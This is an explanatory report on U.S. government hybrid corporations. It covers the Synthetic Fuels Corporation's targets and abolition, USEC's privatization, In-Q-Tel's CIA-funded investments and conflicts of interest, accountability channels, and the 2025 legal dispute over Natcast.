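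Government ownership might not have produced a better result. The government had made the same technical mistake, spending $1.7 billion on AVLIS before the sale. GAO's *USEC Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant "Cold Standby" Plan* (2001) quotes a congressional analysis that expected a government-owned USEC to pay its net profits to the Treasury, which would also have left it short of money to invest. But a government owner could have put the Russian imports ahead of profit without paying compensation, and it could have decided openly whether a domestic plant was worth a subsidy. Instead, taxpayers supported a private company through a series of improvised uranium deals, and there was still no new plant when it went bankrupt.

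## Why did Congress abolish the Synthetic Fuels Corporation?

Congress abolished the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1986 because oil had become cheap and the corporation had produced very little in almost six years. Congress had set it unrealistic output targets, and conflicts of interest and vacancies on its board weakened its support. The failure cost the government relatively little, because most of the corporation's commitments were to pay for fuel that nobody made.

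### Why Congress wanted synthetic fuel

A synthetic fuel is a substitute for oil or natural gas manufactured from another raw material. The corporation's charter, U.S. Congress' *Energy Security Act* (1980), covered fuel made from coal, tar sands and oil shale (a rock that yields oil when heated), as well as hydrogen made from water. While foreign oil was plentiful, these fuels cost too much to compete. According to *Why It Is Difficult to Implement Industrial Policies*, the government maintained only a "feeble" pilot program for coal-based fuels between 1959 and 1968.

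The Arab oil embargo of 1973 revived interest in synthetic fuels, and a second jump in oil prices in 1979 made the matter urgent. *Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz 2012) counts the corporation among three "crash programs" for alternative fuels that followed energy shocks. Its first target, 500,000 barrels a day, came from the amount of oil the US military used, according to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*. The proposal then grew into a plan for a whole industry.

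GAO's *Synthetic Fuels Policy* (1979) supported a separate organization to develop synthetic fuels but warned that putting a corporation outside the federal budget would weaken congressional control. Congress took only part of this advice. Treasury loans to the corporation counted toward the budget totals, but the corporation's own spending did not.

### A corporation with a production target

The Act became law on June 30, 1980. The President appointed all seven directors, with the Senate's consent, to seven-year terms, and could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to the same party. The corporation had no shareholders and, unlike USEC, ran no business of its own. It borrowed from the Treasury to support other companies' plants.

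Even so, the Act declared that the corporation was not a federal agency. Federal employment rules and the Government Corporation Control Act did not apply to it, and most of its decisions needed no environmental impact statement. But Congress limited it to 300 full-time professional employees, a small staff for the size of the task.

The Act set a national goal of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. Congress planned to provide up to $88 billion in two stages. The first stage was $20 billion, minus up to $5.2 billion that other federal agencies committed to synthetic fuels, so the corporation could count on about $14.8 billion. To get the remaining $68 billion, it had to submit a detailed strategy within four years and win Congress's approval. If the corporation used all four years, most of the money would arrive in mid-1984 at the earliest, leaving about three years to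 build the plants for the 1987 target.

### How the corporation could support a plant

The Act told the corporation to prefer price guarantees, loan guarantees and agreements to buy fuel. Direct loans came next, and joint ventures last.

The corporation could guarantee loans for up to 75 percent of a plant's estimated cost, plus part of any overrun. If the borrower defaulted, the government would repay the lenders. In a joint venture, the corporation could pay up to 60 percent of the cost of a smaller demonstration plant and own a matching share, but its partners had to manage the plant. If no one proposed an acceptable private project, it could own up to three plants itself and hire contractors to build and run them.

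Under a price guarantee, the government promises a producer a minimum price. When the market price *M* is below the guaranteed price *G*, the government pays the producer *G* − *M* for each barrel sold, usually up to a fixed total.

In 1981 the Department of Energy gave a guarantee of this kind to Union Oil, later called Unocal, for a shale oil plant at Parachute Creek, Colorado. The corporation later administered the contract. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported in June that Unocal was receiving $46 a barrel when the market price was about $18, so the government owed it about $28 a barrel. The newspaper put the payments on the 200,000 barrels shipped that year at about $5 million, somewhat less than $28 a barrel because both prices moved during the year.

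The contract limited total payments to $400 million. The table shows how the guarantee would work at other market prices, assuming the guaranteed price stays at $46.

| Market price per barrel | Government pays per barrel | Cost of 200,000 barrels to the government | Barrels sold before the $400 million runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0 | $0 | No limit |
| $30 | $16 | $3.2 million | 25 million |
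| $18 | $28 | $5.6 million | 14.3 million |
| $10 | $36 | $7.2 million | 11.1 million |

The price guarantee protected Unocal against low oil prices, but only until the money ran out, which would happen sooner if prices fell further. It did not protect the company if the plant did not work, because the government owed nothing until Unocal produced oil. A loan guarantee is riskier for taxpayers, who may have to pay for a plant that never produces any oil.

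### What the corporation supported

The corporation started slowly. By June 1982 it had spent about $13.7 million, mostly on its own staff and offices, according to GAO's *Evaluation of Administrative Procedures at the Synthetic Fuels Corporation*. It did not plan to sign its first agreement to provide aid until about the end of that November. Oil prices had begun to fall by then.

The corporation's main awards went to the first three plants in the table below. Great Plains, the fourth, got its support from the Department of Energy.

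| Plant | Product | Federal support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool Water, California | Gas from coal, burned to make electricity | $120 million price guarantee from the corporation | Started up in 1984 and ran well at first |
| Dow, Louisiana | Gas from coal | $620 million price guarantee from the corporation | Still under construction when the corporation closed |
| Parachute Creek, Colorado | Oil from shale | $400 million price guarantee from the Department, then $500 million in guarantees from the corporation | Shut down in 1991 |
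| Great Plains, North Dakota | Gas from coal | $1.54 billion loan guarantee from the Department | Sponsors defaulted in 1985, but the plant kept running |

The corporation's three awards totaled $1.24 billion, or 1.4 percent of the planned $88 billion. That total was the most the corporation might have to pay, because the Act required it to count each guarantee at its maximum possible cost. Unocal decided in 1987 not to use its $500 million from the corporation, which reduced the maximum to $740 million.

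The corporation was far short of its production target. In July 1984 GAO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development* reported that it had signed contracts for two plants, which together would produce the equivalent of 9,500 barrels a day, less than 2 percent of the 1987 goal. The corporation told GAO that it planned to award up to $14.8 billion to about twelve projects by early 1985, apparently all the first-stage money it could count on. Even if all of those projects had worked, they would have produced only 132,000 barrels a day.

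Parachute Creek shows how hard the technology was. Construction began in December 1980, and the plant shipped its first oil six years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Unocal to Close the Nation's Last Shale Oil Project*. The plant was designed to produce 10,000 barrels a day but averaged about 4,100 in 1990. When Unocal decided to close it, it had produced 4.5 million barrels, or nine days' worth of the 1987 target. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Alternative-Fuel Prospects Dim as Unocal Quits Shale* put the average subsidy at $25.44 a barrel, or about $114 million of the $400 million available.

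### Resignations and a board that could not vote

President Reagan, who disliked government involvement in markets, appointed Edward Noble chairman of the corporation. Noble signed a letter of intent recommending loan and price guarantees for First Colony, a project to make methanol from peat. Congress asked GAO whether he had the authority to sign it, one of the questions that led to *Circumstances Surrounding the First Colony Peat-to-Methanol Project* (1983).

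In 1984 the corporation's president, Victor Thompson, resigned over alleged conflicts of interest. Noble then had to defend the corporation at a House Committee on Government Operations hearing (*Synthetic Fuels Corporation oversight*, 1984). That September, GAO's *Procedures need strengthening in the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation's conflict of interest* concluded that the corporation had decided conflict-of-interest questions inconsistently or had not documented its decisions properly. This was a serious weakness because the corporation was choosing which companies would get hundreds of millions of dollars.

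Directors resigned too, and for a time the board had no quorum. The Act required four directors for a quorum, so with three the board could not award anything. It also required a majority of all members for any decision, so when only four directors were left, all of them had to agree. If one could not vote on a project because of a financial interest in it, the board could not approve the project unless the other directors decided that the interest was too small to matter.

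The President chose every director of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, subject to Senate approval. A President who disliked the corporation could therefore slow it down by leaving seats empty, even though directors could be dismissed only for cause. COMSAT did not have this problem because its board could have kept working without its three presidential directors. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's board could act again by 1985, when it awarded Unocal $500 million.

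### How Congress closed it

The Act was supposed to keep the corporation open until at least September 1992. In 1984 Congress cut its spending authority by nearly half and dropped the production target. In December 1985 Reagan signed a law that canceled its remaining funds and banned new awards. Congress passed the termination law in April 1986, and the Treasury took over the existing contracts.

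The corporation made one more questionable deal before it closed. In December 1985 Congress dropped $327 million in loan guarantees for Unocal from a spending bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The fate of Unocal's synfuels plant is in doubt* (1985). Early in 1986 the corporation agreed to turn $327 million of Unocal's $500 million price guarantee into a loan guarantee anyway. A lawsuit described in *Unocal makes progress on start-up* claimed that this violated the ban on new awards. The total stayed the same, but taxpayers would have had to repay lenders even if the new equipment failed. In 1987 GAO advised against spending the $500 million because it was uncertain whether the project would work or pay for itself.

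### Did cheap oil or bad management cause the failure?

Falling oil prices best explain the shortage of projects. Industry officials told GAO in 1984 that companies had abandoned or postponed plants mainly because of the weak economy, the oil glut, uncertainty about future prices, and the large investment each plant needed. They also blamed a 1982 tax law that reduced the return on large construction projects.

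Price guarantees were meant to protect producers when oil was cheap, but sponsors still had to risk their own money on unproven plants. The Act did not allow contracts that guaranteed a profit, and it required the corporation to review each price guarantee within ten years of first production. Cheap oil also made the guarantees more expensive for the government. Subsidizing all the fuel needed to meet the 1987 target at Unocal's rate of $28 would have cost about $5.1 billion a year.

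Some people at the 1984 hearing blamed the managers instead of the program. Hans Landsberg, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, blamed both in Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*. He thought the managers behaved like investment bankers, checking whether applicants were creditworthy when they should have been promoting new technology. Their conduct hurt the corporation in Congress, but if they had signed contracts faster in 1981, before prices fell, taxpayers would probably have lost more money.

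The Synthetic Fuels Corporation could not have met its 1987 target under any management. The target of 500,000 barrels a day required ten plants producing 50,000 barrels a day each, all working at full capacity within seven years. Nobody had built a plant of that size, and Landsberg estimated that each would cost $3.5–4.5 billion, or $35–45 billion for all ten. By early 1983, the Congressional Research Service (1983) said that producing 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major accomplishment.

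Congress's deeper mistake was to set production targets in law before anyone knew what the fuel would cost or whether the plants would work. Landsberg argued that the main goal should have been to learn. Congress could have learned from a few plants using different processes which ones worked and what they cost, and those results would have been useful whatever happened to the price of oil. The Act did call for a wide range of technologies, but its output targets encouraged everyone to judge the corporation by the number of barrels produced.

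### Was closing it early a success?

Taxpayers avoided spending most of the $88 billion, which is the argument for calling the early closure a success, but the closure was only partly responsible for the savings. Sponsors had already withdrawn from many projects, and the preference for price guarantees meant that the government owed nothing for plants that produced no fuel.

Landsberg thought abolition could prove unwise. He expected oil to become expensive again and wanted a new program with realistic goals, based on lessons from the first. His concern was reasonable because Congress had created the corporation as insurance against another oil shock, and closing it removed most of that insurance. But a better research program would not have needed $88 billion or a target of two million barrels a day, so Congress was right to end this one. Congress continued a small part of the effort by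 giving the Department of Energy $400 million for cleaner ways to burn coal.

### The plant that kept running

Great Plains turns coal into gas that can replace natural gas, and it worked much better than Parachute Creek. It reached commercial production in late 1984, but falling energy prices had already damaged its finances. In April 1984 the corporation tentatively offered the project up to $790 million in price guarantees, according to GAO. The final offer of $720 million depended on the Department of Energy agreeing to new repayment terms for the loan it had guaranteed. The Department refused because it thought oil and gas prices were too low for the plant to be economical, according to GAO's *Status of the Great Plains Coal Gasification Project* (1985). The sponsors defaulted, and the Department had to take over the plant.

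The Department of Energy took nearly three years to sell the plant and held talks with 17 possible buyers, GAO reported in 1989. The buyer, a subsidiary of the power company Basin Electric, agreed to share future revenue with the government. By February 2009, the plant had run for more than twenty years and the Department had received $380 million under this agreement, according to its *DOE Receives $57.2 Million in Revenue Sharing Agreement* (2009). That was about a quarter of the original loan guarantee, without adjusting for inflation or counting other proceeds from the sale.

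The plant could keep running largely because taxpayers had taken over the construction debt, so the new owner did not have to earn enough to repay it. Its survival therefore doesn't show that the Department chose projects better than the corporation did. Unocal lost $22 million in 1989 and $7 million in 1990 at its Parachute Creek plant, even with the subsidy, and then closed it.

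## How does In-Q-Tel let the CIA invest in private technology?

In-Q-Tel is a private nonprofit company that pays start-ups to adapt their technology for American intelligence agencies and usually takes a small ownership stake in them. A group of private citizens founded it in 1999 at the CIA's request. Congress agreed to fund In-Q-Tel but did not charter it. Reinert writes in *In-Q-Tel* that the CIA "chartered" the company, but this charter is only a five-year agreement between the two. This arrangement lets the CIA influence what start-ups build without owning or running them.

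Like In-Q-Tel, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation paid other companies, but it offered hundreds of millions of dollars for a single plant. Most of the payments to start-ups In-Q-Tel has disclosed are around $1 million.

The CIA led the world in some technologies when it developed the U-2 spy plane in the 1950s, but by 1998 its managers thought it was falling behind private companies in computing. Small companies often refused government work because federal contracting rules added so much cost. The CIA therefore used special powers in a 1949 law to write an agreement with In-Q-Tel outside those rules, according to Yannuzzi's *In-Q-Tel* (2000), written by a member of the CIA team that designed the company. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, led the founders.

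In-Q-Tel had about $28 million in its first year. By June 2001 the CIA had given it only about $81 million, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001), so the $150 million that GAO reports as its starting money must cover several years.

### From a list of problems to a product

The process starts inside the CIA, where in 1999 a liaison office of 13 employees, the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, asked the agency's eighty or more offices what technology they needed. It received about 500 suggestions and cut them to a short unclassified list. These details come from a review by a panel of business executives, BENS's *The Report of the Independent Panel on the Central Intelligence Agency In-Q-Tel* (2001), which LittleSis' *About Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence (In-Q-Tel)* reproduces. The list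 covered information security, safe use of the internet, links between incompatible computer systems, and ways to combine different kinds of data. The liaison office also managed In-Q-Tel's contract and was supposed to find people in the CIA who would use the products.

In-Q-Tel then looks for companies. It began with established contractors. One of them, SAIC, won two early projects, which made some people doubt that In-Q-Tel could reach anyone new. In September 1999 newspapers described it as the CIA's venture capital firm, and more than 250 small companies sent in ideas. *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025) reports that In-Q-Tel now examines about 1,000 companies a year, many of which its staff find by cold-calling. Business Insider's *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups* adds that the technology should be useful to the agencies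 within 36 months.

This research has some value even when In-Q-Tel doesn't invest, because the company passes its findings to the agencies. One CIA science director told Steve Bowsher, now In-Q-Tel's chief executive, that what he got from the company was "no surprises".

A typical deal joins a small equity stake to a paid development contract. In March 2003, for example, In-Q-Tel agreed to pay the search-software company Convera $1,532,500 to improve its products for intelligence agencies, according to In-Q-Tel's *$1.5 Million Contract Funds Product Development and Investment in Convera* (2003). The contract usually matters more than the stake, because a paying customer can ask for changes that a small shareholder has little power to secure. By March 2001 In-Q-Tel had spent about $30.1 million on programs and pilots and only $2.6 million on equity.

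The Wall Street Journal's *CIA's Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in Shadows* (2016) describes one such change. In-Q-Tel invested in the drone maker CyPhy Works in 2015 and suggested modifications to a drone powered through a tether. The government uses the new version, which private customers can also buy. In another case, an unmanned blimp made by the start-up Altaeros tore apart in the air during a demonstration. The agency that wanted the blimp suggested buying stronger fabric from a military supplier, and the next version worked.

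The start-up keeps ownership of what it invents. Under the original agreement, the government received a permanent license to use the invention for its own purposes, though the CIA could accept narrower rights to close a deal. The Journal reported that In-Q-Tel obtained no rights to technology, which is correct about ownership but omits the government's license, unless the terms had changed by 2016.

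If the CIA or another agency tests a product and likes it, the agency buys it under a separate contract with its maker, not from In-Q-Tel.

Under the original arrangement, half the profit from a stake paid for more In-Q-Tel projects, and the other half went to technology projects that the CIA chose. By 2016, according to the Journal, In-Q-Tel could keep its profits and put them into new projects.

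The Journal found that In-Q-Tel ran almost all its investment decisions past the CIA, although it did not formally need the agency's approval. The CIA also supplies most of the money, draws up the list of problems and is the main customer. This gives it much more influence over In-Q-Tel than the President had over COMSAT through three directors on its board.

### Keyhole

The National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), which made maps for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, had huge collections of satellite pictures. Keyhole, a small company in Mountain View, California, had software that could stream these pictures over a network and turn them into a three-dimensional model users could explore. In February 2003 NIMA invested in Keyhole through In-Q-Tel, according to Route Fifty's *In-Q-Tel investment proves its worth in Iraq* (2003).

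In-Q-Tel (2003) announced in June that NIMA had the software working in the Pentagon within two weeks and had used it to support American troops in Iraq. Google later bought Keyhole and released a commercial version of the software, called Google Earth, in 2005.

Two weeks is too short to develop much, and television networks used the same technology. In-Q-Tel seems to have given NIMA quick access to a product that mostly existed already, and given Keyhole money and an important customer. This is good evidence that the model can be faster than ordinary government purchasing, but not that Google Earth needed the CIA's help.

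Keyhole also shows how the CIA can lose influence over a company. After Google bought Keyhole, the agencies presumably had no more say than any other customer. In-Q-Tel was also an early investor in Palantir, which supplies data analysis to the military and intelligence agencies. Palantir's market value had reached about $250 billion by 2025, so a development contract worth $1 million would hardly affect what it does.

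### What the 2001 panel found

Congress ordered the 2001 review to find out whether the "experiment" had worked. The CIA asked Business Executives for National Security (BENS), a nonprofit group, to carry it out. Several of the thirty panel members were skeptical at first, and some ran firms that could see In-Q-Tel as a government-funded competitor. The panel still concluded that the model made sense and that In-Q-Tel's progress was impressive for a two-year-old company.

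The results were modest. In-Q-Tel had looked at more than 750 proposals and contracted for 23. Five technologies were ready for the CIA to use or see demonstrated, and the agency had run three pilots. CIA briefers had used one product, an electronic briefing system, with the president-elect. A person who tested another product said it finished in minutes a job his technicians had expected to take two or three days.

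Most of the obstacles were inside the CIA. A new product had to pass as many as six review boards before it could be added to the agency's computer systems. Analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the news than from their own agency. The liaison office put more effort into overseeing In-Q-Tel than introducing it to possible users. In-Q-Tel could therefore find good technology and still fail because nobody at the CIA adopted it.

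The BENS panel also found that Congress, the CIA and In-Q-Tel each judged success differently, and it recommended a shared set of measures. The panel advised In-Q-Tel not to take on other agencies until it had succeeded at the CIA. In-Q-Tel made the Keyhole investment for NIMA less than two years later, and has since received money from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Defense Department.

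### Money and investments since 2001

The table uses tax filings collected in ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc* and, for 2025, in Siviq's *In Q Tel Inc*. "Contributions" appears to be mostly government money. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year to March | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 46.2 | 178.0 |
| 2016 | 91.4 | 112.8 | 74.5 | 472.5 |
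| 2021 | 115.9 | 324.4 | 107.1 | 928.1 |
| 2024 | 103.3 | 108.3 | 141.6 | 997.5 |
| 2025 | 114.2 | 132.1 | 134.1 | 980.6 |

Revenue jumped in 2021 because of $202 million that the filing lists under program services. This was probably investment profit, since the same line was negative in 2024 and customer fees can't be negative.

The founders hoped that In-Q-Tel would eventually support itself, but contributions still made up 86 percent of its revenue in the year to March 2025. The 2001 panel had warned that a large profit would weaken the CIA's control, because the agency would have to rely on its contract and the trustees instead of the yearly budget. This has partly happened, since In-Q-Tel held about $394 million in cash and publicly traded securities in March 2025, enough to cover nearly three years of expenses and delay the effects of a funding cut.

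In-Q-Tel had made about 325 investments by 2016 and had backed more than 800 companies by 2025. It keeps the total amount secret, but German estimated at least $1.8 billion from its tax filings.

In-Q-Tel also measures how much private money goes into the companies it funds. It reported $2.15 for each dollar of its own in 2001, about $15 by 2016 and about $40 by 2025. Some investors follow its choices because its technical checks are unusually thorough. One chief executive remembered "a bunch of PhDs" asking questions in his office for two or three months. But In-Q-Tel prefers companies that can also sell to private customers, and other investors would have backed some of them anyway.

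### How many products do agencies use?

Yannuzzi wrote in 2000 that In-Q-Tel would be a failure if CIA managers did not use its products, even if the companies did well commercially. Bowsher still describes the goal as "pilots and adoptions". There seems to be no public count of adoptions, and many customers are secret, so outsiders can't apply the test In-Q-Tel's founders chose.

Evidence of In-Q-Tel's results comes mostly from stories told by the companies it funds. Bounce Imaging makes a ball covered with cameras that soldiers or police can throw into a room before they enter. It had about $1 million in yearly business before In-Q-Tel invested in 2018. It expected $15 million in 2025, and expected the Defense Department to have nearly 1,000 of its systems by the end of that year. Its chief executive said people he trusted had told him that some units stopped suffering a particular kind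 of casualty after they began using the camera.

He may well be right, but he sells the camera and cannot say which units use it. The stories are also a biased sample, because companies whose products the agencies rejected have less reason to talk to reporters.

### Trustees, pay and secrecy

In-Q-Tel's trustees often have jobs or investments in the industry it funds. A 2016 Wall Street Journal investigation found that nearly half of them had a financial connection to a company In-Q-Tel had backed. The newspaper counted at least 17 investments in companies with some link to a trustee, and in three cases the trustee sat on the company's board. Many of the links were indirect, such as an investment by the trustee's employer, so Business Insider overstated the finding when it said that a trustee had a financial stake in all 17.

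Charles Boyd, a retired general, joined the boards of In-Q-Tel and the virtual-reality company Forterra in 2006. He recommended that In-Q-Tel invest in Forterra, which it did the next year. Boyd said he took no part in the decision to invest. Forterra closed in 2010 with heavy losses for its investors, and he said he had received only $5,000 from it.

Another trustee, Peter Barris, helped run a venture capital firm that already owned part of the data-storage company Cleversafe when In-Q-Tel invested in 2010. He and In-Q-Tel said he neither recommended nor voted on the investment. He later joined Cleversafe's board and was on it in 2015, when the company agreed to be sold for $1.3 billion.

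In-Q-Tel replied that it needs people with industry connections to find good technology. Ronald Gilson, a law professor at Columbia, told The Wall Street Journal that people without commercial ties to the industry "are not much use". In-Q-Tel's rules let trustees recommend companies they have ties to, as long as they disclose the ties to In-Q-Tel and the CIA and stay out of the review and the vote. A CIA spokesman said these safeguards had worked well.

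This is a good reason to have such trustees, but not to let them recommend companies whose boards they sit on. In-Q-Tel said Forterra was the only company it had funded that way, so a ban would have prevented one investment, which lost money. The 17 linked investments were only about 5 percent of the total, although the Journal may have missed others among the more than 100 that In-Q-Tel had not announced.

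The current policy still requires disclosure and recusal, but trustees without a conflict can vote to waive the recusal. The filing for the year to March 2025 reports a $593,748 transaction involving one trustee.

In-Q-Tel pays well above government levels. Its chief executive earned roughly $2 million a year in 2016, and the latest filing lists Bowsher's total pay as nearly $4 million. The 2001 panel thought the pay scheme was high for the public sector but reasonable for the private sector, from which In-Q-Tel had to recruit. Sue Gordon, a former CIA officer who helped to start In-Q-Tel, told German that the head of the defense contractor Northrop Grumman makes far more, but this is a poor comparison because Northrop is a vastly larger company. Venture capital firms are a better comparison, and In-Q-Tel competes with them for staff. But their partners usually have to make money for investors,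 while the public can't check whether In-Q-Tel is succeeding.

In-Q-Tel never discloses how much it has invested in a company, and it does not publish its financial statements or its conflict-of-interest policy. Its tax filings show some payments, such as $1.6 million to the encrypted-messaging company Wickr for development work, but Dugan (2021) pointed out that these figures are hard to interpret.

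People familiar with the unannounced investments told the Journal that some were secret for national security reasons, and others were secret because the start-ups did not want people to know about their ties to intelligence agencies. National security is a good reason to hide a customer or a product, but a start-up's embarrassment is a much weaker reason for In-Q-Tel to hide how it spends public money. In-Q-Tel could at least publish the total number of products that agencies have adopted.

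### Other government funds

Other agencies tried similar arrangements. *Assessing National Security Venture Capitalist Initiatives* (2004) lists the Army's OnPoint fund and programs in the Navy and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Carlson (2006), in *Govt Agencies Aim Capital at Private Sector*, reported that these agencies were much quieter about their investments than the CIA, and that critics thought the trend was risky. NASA started the Red Planet Capital fund in 2006 but soon gave it up, and neither it nor OnPoint became as prominent as In-Q-Tel.

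The Defense Department's Office of Strategic Capital, established in 2022, mainly offers loans and loan guarantees, so it resembles the Synthetic Fuels Corporation more than In-Q-Tel. Loans suit a company that needs to build a factory and expects enough revenue to repay them. They are less useful for a start-up with an unfinished product, and a lender has less reason than a customer to help redesign that product.

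## Who can hold a hybrid to account?

Outsiders can hold a hybrid to account only in the ways its legal form allows, and Congress often chooses a hybrid to rule out some of those ways. COMSAT answered mainly to the FCC, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to Congress, and In-Q-Tel to the CIA. When the government sold USEC, the company lost most of its public supervisors but kept a public task.

### Which channels reached which company?

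The table compares the four companies' legal positions. A "yes" means that a channel existed, not that anybody used it well.

| Channel | COMSAT | USEC before its sale | USEC after its sale | Synthetic Fuels Corporation | In-Q-Tel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional budget | No | Yes, though it lived mostly on sales | Only for special federal aid | Yes | Yes, through the CIA |
| Federal audit | No, but the FCC saw its accounts | Yes | Only of its dealings with the government | Yes | Limited |
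| Public-records law | No | Yes | No | Similar rule in its charter | No |
| Civil-service and purchasing rules | No | At most partly | No | Mostly no | No |
| Directors the President appointed | 3 of 15 | 5 of 5 | None | 7 of 7 | None |
| Courts | Yes, except for most acts as signatory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private shareholders | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Yearly budgets give Congress its strongest routine control, because a body that needs the money has to keep justifying itself. Congress used this power against the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, first cutting its funds and then canceling them. COMSAT funded itself from its own revenue, so Congress could only rewrite its charter, as it did in 1969 and 2000. In-Q-Tel is in between, because it takes money from the CIA every year but has large savings.

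An auditor can tell Congress where the money went but cannot force anyone to stop a practice it objects to. After GAO found that the Department of Energy had broken the law in selling uranium through USEC, the Department made more transfers that GAO questioned.

The Freedom of Information Act, the main federal public-records law, covers agencies and corporations that the government owns or controls. It did not cover COMSAT, because having three of the fifteen directors did not give the government control. USEC's board discussed the company's sale while the government still owned it, but those discussions became public only because a union sued. Once private, USEC had to disclose little more than the financial information required of any listed company. In-Q-Tel has no listed shares, so outsiders have to rely on its tax filings.

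Civil-service and purchasing rules limit favoritism by setting procedures for hiring, pay and contracts in advance. Of a hybrid's legal exemptions, the one from these rules is the easiest to defend, since In-Q-Tel exists partly because small companies refused to deal with federal contracting. But an exempt hybrid needs its own safeguards against insiders who steer money to their friends, and In-Q-Tel's rules on trustees' conflicts of interest are weaker than they should be.

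Courts can enforce a charter's limits, but the process is slow and requires someone who has the right to sue and can afford to. PanAmSat's lawsuit against COMSAT took almost eight years, and COMSAT's immunity kept the most important evidence out of the case.

Shareholders have good reason to watch managers closely, but their concern is profit. USEC's shareholders received payouts shortly before the company got out of its promise to keep both plants open. Customers are often a better check if they can go elsewhere, as COMSAT's could once companies had laid fiber-optic cables.

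### The Government Corporation Control Act

During the Depression and the Second World War, federal agencies set up many corporations, some of them under state law. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025), a Justice Department opinion advising the executive branch, Congress investigated and found that the corporations could spend large sums without much congressional supervision. Congress also found that federal work done by corporations formed under state law had come to depend on the law of the state where they were incorporated.

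Congress passed the Government Corporation Control Act in 1945 to deal with both problems. It required wholly owned government corporations to submit yearly budgets and undergo audits, and it gave the Treasury some control over their bank accounts and borrowing. It also barred agencies from creating or acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" unless a law specifically authorized it. An agency may still hire an existing private company.

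The Act's financial controls covered the government-owned USEC. They did not apply to COMSAT because the government did not own it, and Congress exempted the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. All three complied with the rule on creating corporations because Congress had authorized each by law.

The rule is harder to apply when officials help private citizens set up a company. The Office of Legal Counsel has asked whether the founders had ties to the agency, how much the agency supported them, and whether it helped write the company's founding documents. Officials may encourage people to start a company but may not exercise "undue control" over how the founders do it. A 2025 dispute over a nonprofit called Natcast centered on this distinction.

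### Natcast

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center that would do research, build prototypes and train workers. The center had to be a consortium of public and private members, but Congress did not specify who should run it.

Officials wanted an independent nonprofit that would last for decades. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) draws on anonymous interviews with trustees and officials involved, some of whom cited the Belgian research center imec as an inspiration. Imec began in 1984 entirely on government money, and by 2024 it got 75 percent of its budget from industry. A former adviser to the Department said independence was partly meant to protect long-term research from yearly changes in federal funding.

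The Department of Commerce had no such nonprofit to hire, so in 2023 it chose a five-member committee, which picked a board of trustees. The trustees incorporated Natcast in Delaware that October. On January 16, 2025, four days before President Trump took office, the Department signed an agreement for Natcast to run the center for ten years. The Department announced the award as up to $6.3 billion, though it and its lawyers later put the maximum at $7.4 billion.

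In August 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick (2025), told Natcast that the agreement had never been valid and that the Department would not honor it. The Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took over the center the same day.

The Office of Legal Counsel gave three reasons for finding that Natcast's creation was illegal:

- **No authorization.** Congress had ordered a consortium, not a corporation. In the same law it had told the Secretary of Energy to create a nonprofit foundation, so it knew how to authorize one.
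- **The Department had established Natcast.** It chose the committee that chose the trustees. It also gave them a 249-page guidebook with draft bylaws, which they followed closely. One trustee had been a senior counselor to the Secretary of Commerce and had helped to choose the selection committee.
- **Natcast acted as an agency.** Its only function was to do a job that Congress had given to the Department, with money that Congress had appropriated for that job.

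The officials who created Natcast based their legal case for it on Congress's instruction to set up a public-private consortium and on the Secretary's broad power to make contracts and "other transactions". They also said in their public notice that the committee and the trustees would act independently of the Department. The Office of Legal Counsel had informally told them that the plan complied with the 1945 Act, though it warned that the question was close and the legal risk significant.

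That earlier advice relied on a 2006 opinion about a lumber settlement between the United States and Canada. American trade officials were to choose a group of private citizens, who would choose the directors of a new foundation. The Office thought then that the officials had probably not established the foundation, partly because its directors could change its bylaws. In 2025 it withdrew this reasoning, pointing out that almost any corporation can change its bylaws, so under that test an agency would almost never count as having established one.

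In a letter to its members, Natcast (2025) called itself a neutral and nonpolitical operator under close supervision. The Department reviewed its work weekly, monthly and quarterly, approved its operating budget, and had to agree in advance to spending on major projects. Natcast had also received a clean audit. But Natcast did not answer the legal argument, because these facts do not show that the Department had the power to create it.

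The government had the better argument on authorization. Congress required specific permission so that agencies could not read a power to create corporations into general language, and the officials relied on general language. Whether the Department had "established" Natcast is a closer question, because the Office's own lawyers had reached different conclusions about it. The counselor who helped choose the committee then became a trustee, which makes it hard to believe the process was independent.

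Lutnick's conclusion that the agreement was void is less secure. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote only that Natcast's illegal creation "could, under certain circumstances" affect the validity of the Department's contracts. A court might have asked whether Natcast deserved compensation for relying on the government's promises. The Office gave that reliance little weight because Natcast's leaders had helped to create the arrangement and presumably knew the risk.

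Some of the political accusations were weaker still. The Department of Commerce quoted Lutnick calling Natcast a "semiconductor slush fund" that enriched Biden loyalists, but Natcast had drawn only $50 million of the $7.4 billion, or about 0.7 percent. Lutnick's complaint about the contract had more substance. The contract left out the usual clause that lets the government end an agreement for its own convenience, which limited what a later administration could do.

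People involved in the project also disagreed about whether the Department had too little control over Natcast or too much. Zhang reported that members of both administrations thought it had too little, while a former trustee objected to the Department's veto over all of Natcast's programs. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, extensive continuing control might have been a separate violation of the 1945 Act, while too little might have been an unconstitutional transfer of government power to a private body. Congress could have solved the first problem by authorizing Natcast and reduced the second by stating clearly what it could decide for itself.

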